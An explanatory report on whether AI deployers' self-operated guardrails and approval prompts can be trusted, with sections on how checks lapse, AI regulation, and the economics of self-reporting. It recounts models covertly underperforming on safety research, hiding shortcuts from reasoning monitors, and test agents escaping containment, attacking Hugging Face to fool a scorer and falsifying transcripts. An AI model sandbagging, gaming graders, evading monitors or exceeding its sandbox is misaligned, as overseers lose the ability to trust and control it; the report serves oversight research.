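# Can AI deployers' own safety checks be trusted without outside verification?

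## What is a deployer-operated safety check, and how can it be skipped?

A deployer-operated safety check is a test that an organisation runs on its own AI system while people are using it, to catch harmful requests, answers or actions before they do damage. A bank with a chatbot may scan each answer for other customers' account numbers. A software company may let an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as running commands or sending messages) work on its code, but require an employee to approve each command. In both cases the organisation that profits from the system also operates the check, keeps the records and can turn the check off. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust the organisation's own report that its checks are in place.

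Four parties matter here. The developer trains the model; European Union law calls it the provider. The deployer puts a system built on that model into use. The user types the request or has the agent act for them, and the regulator is a public body with legal power over the other three. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as large AI laboratories often do. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also runs Claude Code, a coding agent built on them, so it is both developer and deployer. A retailer that pays to send its customers' questions to Claude is only a deployer. A laboratory can see more of what an agent does when it is also the deployer. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but in agents that customers had built they saw only separate actions, with no reliable way to join them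 into sessions.

### One request through a guarded system

A guardrail is software around a model that inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls (the model's instructions to other programs) and can block or change them. Microsoft's guardrails can check the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant to cancel an order and refund a card. The request first reaches a gateway, which is software that routes the shop's traffic to the model. If a rule requires it, the gateway alters the text, for instance by masking the card number. It then sends the text to the model and runs an input check for abuse, such as an attempt to talk the model out of its instructions. TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, runs this check while the model works, so that it adds no delay when nothing is wrong, and cancels the model's work if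 the check fails. Next, the model proposes a tool call to refund the order. A tool-call check can inspect the amount and the account before the payment software receives them, and another can inspect what that software sends back. The model then writes a reply, which goes through an output check before the customer sees it. The gateway also logs which checks ran, how long each took and its result.

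The checks range from simple to elaborate. Some match keywords or the pattern of a card number. Others use a small model trained to classify harmful text, or prompt a large model to judge it. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* includes a template in which a model receives the user's message and a list of company rules, then outputs yes or no on whether to block the message. The model that judges the message can be the same one the guardrail protects.

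### How a check comes not to run

A deployer can skip a safety check without acting in bad faith. The settings that keep a check from running are ordinary, vendors describe them openly, and most have a legitimate use.

A check may be off until someone turns it on. According to *Guardrails*, a product manual from the software-testing company BrowserStack, the feature is inactive until the customer asks for it, and each new rule starts as a draft that enforces nothing. Microsoft, by contrast, applies a default guardrail to the models it sells, and only customers it has approved can turn off the main content checks. However, an agent's guardrail fully replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, a deployer sets a violence check on the model but gives the agent a guardrail that covers only user input and final output, so nothing scans the agent's tool calls for violence.

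Other checks run only on requests that someone has attached them to. LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, the guide to another gateway, describes running a check on every request as an optional setting. Microsoft lets a single request carry its own guardrail, which overrides the deployment's. Output checks can also be skipped when an answer is streamed, meaning that it appears piece by piece as the model writes it. These checks usually need the complete text, so TrueFoundry skips them on streamed answers, and MuleSoft, which sells a competing gateway, does not moderate streamed answers either. A chatbot that streams every answer can therefore have an output check in its configuration that never runs.

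A check can also run without changing anything. TrueFoundry has an audit mode, LiteLLM has a logging-only mode, and Amazon Web Services' *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode. In each mode, the guardrail records what it finds but lets the request through. This is a sensible way to try out a new rule, and TrueFoundry advises customers to begin there. But if a deployer never starts enforcing the rule, the harmful answers it logs still reach users.

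A check can also be skipped by failing open, which means letting a request through unchecked when the guardrail errors or times out. Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models completes requests without filtering if the filter is down or too slow, according to its *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the same success code as a filtered one, and only an error message in one field of the data shows the difference. BrowserStack promises the same behaviour ("A guardrail never breaks your application"), but it records each skipped check. TrueFoundry lets the customer choose, and calls ignoring the guardrail's errors "the safest default", though it is safe only in the sense that it keeps the application running. The alternative is to block every request while the guardrail is down. Deployers would hear about that outage at once, but they may not notice that answers are going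 unchecked.

Coverage is the share of requests on which a required check actually ran. Suppose a deployer requires an output check on a million answers a month. Its gateway skips the check on the 300,000 answers that are streamed, and the check times out on another 7,000. Coverage is then 69.3 per cent, even though the settings page shows the check as on the whole time.

Vendors also sell ways to apply safety checks to more model calls. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a setting that lets a head office impose one guardrail on every model call its departments make through the service. The departments cannot alter it. This protects the head office against its own staff but does little for an outsider, because the head office still decides what the guardrail contains and which models it covers.

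### When the check is a person

The best figures on skipped checks come from coding agents, because their usual safeguard is to have a person approve the next action by clicking on a prompt, and the software's maker can count the clicks. That person often works for the deployer.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. Anthropic interpreted the rise as trust growing gradually, and noted that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. On this reading, people move from approving each action in advance to interrupting the agent as it works.

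Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was more critical of permission prompts. It reported that users approve 97 per cent of them and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. For Anthropic, a research vendor also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The size of this gap deserves some caution, because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than an engineer on a live system, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend. These reasons account less well for the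 decline within sessions, which fits the suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

Evidence from outside the company supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 programmers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do so as the rest (61 per cent against 67 per cent), and chance could explain the difference. People who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not random and the answers rely on memory, but respondents had little reason to make themselves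 look careless.

Automatic approval sometimes contributes to bad outcomes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. In 31 cases, which may overlap with those 80, the approval prompt had shown the user a command without showing what it would do to the files.

### Why a deployer would skip a check

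Delay is the most measurable reason for skipping a check. Microsoft says each point where a guardrail runs adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, and it advises customers with heavy traffic to start with essential controls only. The delay is barely noticeable for one question and one answer. But an agent that makes 20 tool calls, with a check before and after each call and on the first input and last output, goes through 42 checks. If they run one after another, they add 2.1 to 4.2 seconds.

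Checks also cost money. AWS charges for each guardrail that an organisation enforces, and a check that uses a large model to make a judgement needs an extra model call each time it runs. Price evidently affects adoption, since Anthropic made its automatic check the default for most Claude Code subscribers and stopped charging them for it in the same announcement.

Complaints from wrongly blocked customers are probably the strongest reason deployers skip safety checks. In April 2026, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum answered a customer's question about filtering by recommending that the customer apply for the restricted access needed to turn it off, to avoid false alarms in production (Mohanty, 2026). The advice was reasonable for that customer, but it also shows where the pressure to skip checks comes from. A false alarm loses the deployer a sale today, while the harm from a missing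 check may come much later, fall on somebody else, or never be discovered.

### Four claims in one

When a deployer says "We have guardrails", it may mean that a check is installed, that it ran on a particular request, that it works, or that somebody acted on its alarms. A deployer can truthfully claim one of these even when another is false.

Whether a check is installed is the easiest thing to establish about it, but even this is hard for an outsider. An outsider can send the chatbot something objectionable and see it refuse, but the refusal may come from the model's training rather than a guardrail. The settings in the deployer's account would show whether a guardrail is installed. A deployer can show them to a visitor, but the visitor learns only what the settings were during the visit.

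The software can often show whether the check ran on a given request, but only to the deployer. LiteLLM can attach to a response a list of the checks that ran, with start and end times, and the list is empty if none did. The response data in AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails* identify the guardrail and show whether it was imposed at the level of the request, the account or the organisation. This information goes to the deployer's program, which need not pass it to the user. The deployer can also edit or delete its copy, unless the record is backed by something like a signed statement from protected hardware. The model's developer sees a little more than the public does. Anthropic estimated that 80 per cent of the tool calls from its business customers' agents came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard. A Claude model made that estimate from the text around each call, and the company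 warns that it may be unable to observe some safeguards.

A deployer needs examples with known answers to show that a check works. BrowserStack requires such a test before a rule goes live and reports precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of harmful items the rule caught). But the customer supplies the examples, so it can pass by choosing easy ones. An outsider with access to the system can test it on harder examples, while one without access has only the deployer's published figure to rely on, and error rates vary a good deal with the test.

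The follow-up to an alarm is the least visible part of a safety check. A guardrail blocks a request automatically, but someone still has to find out why the attacks keep coming or why the agent keeps trying to delete things. Only 20 per cent of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. Claude Code switches from the automatic check to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the hardest cases go back to the people who approve 97 per cent of what they see.

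The gaps in a check compound. If a logging-only check runs on 90 per cent of requests and recognises 80 per cent of the harmful ones it sees, and staff follow up half of its alarms, then someone deals with 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 per cent, of the harmful requests. Even this figure assumes that harmful requests are no more common among the unchecked ones. That is optimistic, since Wu and colleagues found more unreviewed approval among people who gave their agents more freedom.

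### Who does the checking

Nearly everything described so far is first-party checking, in which a firm examines itself. In second-party checking, someone with a business interest in the firm examines it, such as a customer who inspects a supplier or a developer that monitors how deployers use its model. Microsoft acts as a second party when it decides which customers may turn filters off. It knows more about those customers than an outsider would, but it also sells to them.

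Third-party checking brings in an outside body. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which attacked Anthropic's automatic check, shared some of the successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again on the withheld attacks. Across both sets, the proportion of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The withheld set makes this better evidence than a self-test, but it still bears only on whether the check works, and Anthropic both took part in the exercise and published the result. A government inspector is also a third party, but one whose access is required by law and whom the firm does not choose.

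There is very little evidence on how honestly deployers report on their safety checks, because hardly anyone has measured guardrails in use independently of the firms that run them. Pollution control and workplace safety have a longer record of self-reporting. Factories measure their own emissions and employers keep their own injury records. A bad report hurts the firm that files it, inspectors seldom visit, and equipment can be off when nobody is looking. But these fields also have independent data, such as air monitors the firm does not control, hospital records, and unannounced repeat measurements. Researchers have compared these data with the firms' own figures, measured the gap, and identified the rules under which it narrowed. The comparison with AI is imperfect because pollution and injuries often leave evidence outside the firm, whereas an unchecked answer can look exactly like a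 checked one.

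## What must AI deployers prove by law, and do they comply?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires an ordinary deployer to prove to an outsider that its guardrails ran. The few companies that train the most advanced models have the heaviest reporting duties. Deployers mostly have to tell people when AI has influenced a decision about them, and keep records in case a regulator asks for them.

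| Law | Whom it binds | From when | Compulsory outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | 2 December 2027 for most uses, 2028 for AI inside regulated products | None for most uses |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Full enforcement since 2 August 2026 | None, but the Commission may test a model |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 | None |
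| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of such models | 1 January 2027 | Annual independent audit of the largest, from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers and developers | 1 January 2027 | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | July 2023 | Annual independent bias audit |

Only the New York City law both binds deployers and requires testing by an outsider. The test measures whether a hiring tool favours one sex or racial group, which is very different from checking whether a chatbot's output filter was on. But no other AI law has a comparable record. The New York City law has been in force for more than three years, and both researchers and state auditors have examined how employers responded to it.

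### Rules for the largest developers

The California, New York and Illinois laws all require developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Developers must also publish transparency reports, and send state officials their risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. Incident reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The laws address extreme harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. They would not normally cover a shop's AI assistant that reveals a customer's card number.

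In California and New York, this amounts to self-reporting. The state's attorney general can act on a false report, but first has to learn that it is false. The attorney general might learn this from employees. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California lets covered employees sue an employer that retaliates against them for whistleblowing. That protection may matter more for skipped checks than for most violations, because a colleague may be the only witness when somebody turns off a filter.

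Illinois added an audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. Developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit them annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer's framework must also cover its practices for ensuring that the framework is carried out. An auditor who compares those practices with the company's logs could catch a safety check that the company documented but never ran.

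However, the auditor tests compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. The law sets the topics it must cover, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models inside the company, but the developer has considerable freedom to decide how much to promise. Suppose a framework commits the company to reviewing 1 per cent of conversations for signs of weapons work. The auditor can check whether staff did this, but the audit doesn't assess whether 1 per cent is enough. A company that promised to review 20 per cent and reviewed 15 would look worse in the audit than one that promised 1 per cent and reviewed that much.

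Illinois will have no audits to learn from until 2028. MultiState presents the delay as time for the field to build auditing expertise, which seems fair, since few people have done this work. The fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union has stronger powers over developers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had its full enforcement role since 2 August 2026, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat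 violation. But the Commission decides when to use these powers, and evaluating a model would reveal little about the guardrails that thousands of deployers have put around it. For example, the evaluation would not detect a retailer's gateway that leaves every streamed answer unchecked.

### Rules for deployers

The EU AI Act puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and access to public services. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties could cover some skipped checks. For example, if the instructions require an output filter, a deployer that leaves it off breaks the law, and the logs may provide proof.

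These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, moving the start date for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments were meant to reduce the regulatory burden and address acknowledged problems in implementing the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Once the duties apply, regulators will be able to demand a deployer's logs, but no outside party will have to read them routinely. Developers of most high-risk systems will assess their own compliance without an outside body.

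Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The narrower replacement covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had sued over the earlier law, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warned that the case might delay the replacement too. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the start date as 1 January 2027. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect the same day.

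Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a Colorado lender that uses a model to score loan applicants must tell them about the model beforehand. If it refuses someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the model played, and the applicant can ask for a human to reconsider. The lender must also keep, for three years, the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". The bill lists version numbers, logs of changes and notes on material changes to safeguards among the examples of what these records "may" include, so a lender that disabled a check for a month might have no record of it. If there is a record, it stays with the lender unless the attorney general asks for it.

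The Colorado law is more demanding about human review. The reviewer must have training, look at the relevant evidence, have the authority to overrule the system, and not simply default to its output. These requirements rule out the habit of approving nearly everything, which is common among users of coding agents, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a reviewer meets them. A reviewer who upholds 97 per cent of refusals may be working with a very good model or may have stopped reading the files. Deployers could check by slipping in cases with known errors, as Anthropic's research vendor did with dangerous commands, but the law does not require this.

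Colorado's law doesn't cover most of the customer-service systems that guardrails protect, such as an online shop's refund assistant. It excludes chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations, provided that nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids such use. It also doesn't count customer-service triage or content moderation as consequential decisions.

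Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The attorney general's office has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement isn't binding and gives businesses nothing to plan around. The Chamber asked for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules. Its complaint about vagueness is reasonable, but the policy is also bad for the public, because checks often lapse unintentionally and a regulator looking for intentional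 violations will tend to pass over those cases.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. Employers must publish the results and include a notice with the job listing. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

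For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits and notices that an applicant could find. Eighteen employers (4.6 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3 per cent) had posted a notice.

These figures cannot be read as a compliance rate of under 5 per cent, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. A company whose software ranks applicants can reason that the ranking does not substantially assist its recruiters, because they read every application and make up their own minds. The company does not have to publish this reasoning, so an applicant who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has judged its tool to be outside the law, or is breaking the law.

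The study does not show how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, so their compliance rate is unknown. If only the 18 with audits did, every covered employer posted its audit. If half of the 391 did, about 9 per cent complied, and if all of them did, 4.6 per cent. Requiring every employer to declare whether it uses such a tool would help, because failing to declare would be a violation and an investigator could disprove a false declaration.

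Since 18 employers posted audits and only 13 posted notices, at least five posted an audit without a notice that the investigators could find. These employers had apparently accepted that the law might apply to them, yet they seem to have met only part of it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the investigators may have missed some notices and an employer can publish an audit without being obliged to.

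Later researchers found the published audits hard to use. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and reported extensive difficulty locating them, archiving them and extracting their contents. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study it did with researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers cannot realistically be expected to find or use the notices and audits. So a deployer can meet the duty to publish without giving the public much to check.

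The better evidence about violations comes from the New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies.

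The auditors found only potential noncompliance, because they faced some of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But that uncertainty probably doesn't explain a gap of 17 to one. Both reviews covered the same employers, and the second set of reviewers looked harder or knew better what to look for. Anyone who relied on the department's figure would have concluded that nearly all the companies were complying, when the department had missed most of the signs that they might not be. Adding an outside check on deployers is therefore not enough by itself, because the outsider can also do the job badly.

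City agencies also deploy AI, under an even looser arrangement. A state audit in August 2026 found that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting or more tools, and the count can't show which because it depends on the agencies' own lists.

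### Promises and voluntary disclosures

Companies have also made safety promises that no law requires. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments dating from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper counted only what companies had made public, which creates a difficulty similar to the hiring study's. A company that guards its weights closely but says little about how, perhaps for good security reasons, gets the same zero as one that does nothing. The scores do show that, two years after the first promises, outsiders often could not tell which companies had kept them.

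Some companies nevertheless publish findings that make them look bad. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had quietly done worse work when a task was framed as safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under that framing, against about 16 per cent when the work was framed as improving AI capabilities. OpenAI said its monitors had mostly missed this. A month earlier, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

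These disclosures are evidence in favour of trusting the companies, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have kept quiet. An outsider could hardly have discovered either problem, since both arose in internal research and training. Both companies gave figures, and OpenAI admitted that its own monitoring had failed.

It is harder to say how far this evidence applies. Outsiders do not know how many such findings the companies left unpublished, so they cannot calculate a rate of disclosure. The findings also differ from the problems that matter most for deployers. A laboratory that reports odd behaviour in a model can expect some credit from other researchers, while a bank that reports having left its output filter off for six weeks can expect complaints and perhaps a lawsuit. Candour about odd model behaviour is therefore weak evidence of candour about lapses in safeguards,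 and a retailer or a bank has no research reputation to gain from reporting either.

### What outside investigators added at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI both built the models and ran the test. It had deliberately left out safeguards that it uses for the public, so the incident provides little evidence about how well those safeguards work. But OpenAI and outside investigators each published an account of the events, which allows a rare comparison.

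OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, on 21 July, that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. It also wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity.

OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was much less flattering. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to, and an agent using an improvised message board. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out Artifactory, a shared store of software packages that they were using to pass messages. Security staff opened an incident the next day, blocked one route of attack and rebuilt the store. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July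 the agents had built another board.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it traced the break-in to its own agents. The July statement's claim of internal discovery was true of that alert, but it left out that the alert came after Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and told the public. Hugging Face had its own logs, which did not depend on OpenAI's monitoring. A customer who gets a bad answer from an unguarded chatbot usually has no such independent record.

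OpenAI also invited in METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

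The investigators also corrected the account of the agents' motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A company whose agents are trying to deceive the scorer has to worry about every automatic check it runs on them, not just about locking up the answers. OpenAI's August account, which drew partly on the investigators' work, also describes the agents' concern with the scorer, though it still calls looking for solutions online a primary driver.

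Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Every case they saw was a small and obvious test, but they noted that more elaborate tampering would be harder to detect. Within the period they examined, they saw no sign that agents had rewritten the main record afterwards. In his summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, a deployer could in good faith hand over logs that misstate what its agents did.

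The investigators got better evidence by pointing out gaps in what OpenAI first gave them. OpenAI had picked the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set was likely to miss some of the activity that led up to the attack. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They revised their report substantially after each return visit.

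But the investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The two sides had agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of them added at OpenAI's request. That excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The public knows about the missed warnings from OpenAI's own disclosure, which no outsider has confirmed. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

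OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because the transcripts were too long for people to read. Much of the reading was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack and that Greenblatt estimated was responsible for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The investigators warned that the models they used as readers were often unreliable and hard to check.

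In late July, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For now, outside investigators come in when a company invites them. Those at OpenAI wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their conclusions on the seven questions.

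## When does it pay a firm to report its own failures?

Economists usually treat a firm's decision to break a rule, or to admit breaking one, as a comparison of costs. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Heyes (2000) applies this to firms in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of later research. A firm obeys a rule if obeying costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

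Suppose an output check costs a deployer $60,000 a year, the fine for leaving it off is $2 million, and an inspector has a 4 per cent chance of finding out. The expected fine is $80,000, so the deployer runs the check. If the chance falls to 2 per cent, the expected fine is $40,000 and it pays to switch the check off. Becker pointed out that a higher punishment can make up for a lower chance of conviction. A 2 per cent chance of a $4 million fine deters as well as a 4 per cent chance of a $2 million fine, at least for a firm that cares only about its average costs. The higher fine also takes half as many inspections.

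### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, gave the offender a further option, which is to confess and pay a smaller fine. Let f be the fine for an unreported violation, r the chance that an inspector finds it, and s the fine after self-reporting. A firm that knows of a violation and keeps quiet expects to pay rf. It therefore reports the violation only if

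s ≤ rf

A firm that faces a $2 million fine and a 4 per cent chance of detection has an expected fine of $80,000 if it stays silent, so it will confess if doing so costs no more than that. A self-report fine of $100,000 would be too high, even though it is a 95 per cent discount. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small for this reason. They added that some offenders underestimate the risk of staying silent or don't know they have broken a rule.

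Such leniency need not encourage violations. If 300 of 1,000 deployers have left off a required check, a regulator that inspects 4 per cent of all deployers at random makes 40 visits and catches 12 violators on average, who pay $24 million in total. If the regulator instead offers an $80,000 fine to violators who report themselves, all 300 do so and also pay $24 million in total. Leaving off the check still costs a deployer $80,000 on average, so deterrence is unchanged, but the regulator now has to inspect only 4 per cent of the other 700 deployers, which takes 28 visits. Heyes reports a similar result from a more complicated model that Arun Malik published in 1993, in which firms that self-report need fewer audits but are punished more often.

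The regulator can't stop inspecting. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), a study of US environmental policy, concluded that self-policing reduces inspection costs but doesn't eliminate them, because a credible deterrent has to remain. If r is zero, rf is also zero, and no firm gains by confessing, however small the penalty for doing so.

The chance that an inspector both visits and recognises the violation, r, is easy to overestimate. In New York City, state auditors found 17 potential breaches of the hiring law where the city's own review had found one. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, a city review had about a 6 per cent chance of catching a violation. If the city reviewed one employer in ten, r would be about 0.6 per cent.

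### The cost of looking

A deployer often doesn't know whether it has a violation to report. If its gateway skips the output check on streamed answers, it may learn this only when an engineer compares the gateway's logs with its traffic. Let i be the cost of looking and p the chance that there is a violation to find. A firm that doesn't look expects to pay prf. A firm that looks pays i whatever happens, and also pays s if it finds and reports a violation, so it expects to pay i + ps. It looks only if

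p(rf − s) ≥ i

Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, gives the same inequality in different notation. The inequality is also a simplified version of the model in Guerrero and Innes (2008), *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, where the firm chooses how much care to take to prevent violations. Here, care is fixed, and therefore so is p.

Suppose that searching for a violation costs $30,000 and the probability of finding one, p, is 0.5. With the same $2 million fine and 4 per cent chance of detection, 0.5 × ($80,000 − s) must be at least $30,000, so the self-report fine, s, can be at most $20,000. A deployer that already knew of its violation would report it for a fine of up to $80,000. The fine must be $60,000 lower for a deployer that has to search first, because only half of searches find a violation and the savings from those must cover the cost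 of all of them.

| Chance of outside detection (r) | Expected fine for silence (rf) | Highest self-report fine at which looking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40,000 | None, even with full immunity |
| 3% | $60,000 | $0 |
| 4% | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $140,000 |

Honest self-reporting therefore depends on outside detection. The less likely a regulator is to detect failures, the more leniency it has to offer firms that report them. In this example, if the chance of detection falls below 3 per cent, even full leniency is not enough, and the regulator would have to pay firms to look for their own failures.

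The result also depends on how likely the deployer thinks a violation is. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent instead of 50, checking doesn't pay until r reaches 15 per cent, even with full immunity. So a deployer that is confident in its guardrail has the least financial reason to check whether the guardrail ran.

When firms can choose how careful to be, leniency towards self-reported violations weakens their incentive to prevent them. Suppose better engineering would cut the chance of a violation from 50 to 25 per cent. At 4 per cent detection, this would save $20,000 in expected fines for a deployer that never looks for violations, but only $5,000 for one that looks and pays $20,000 for each violation it reports. At 10 per cent detection and a self-report fine of $140,000, the savings would be $50,000 and $35,000. A regulator that inspects more can therefore set a higher self-report fine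 and preserve more of the incentive to prevent violations. In Guerrero and Innes's data from US states, sweeping immunity was associated with more toxic pollution, which is consistent with leniency reducing prevention.

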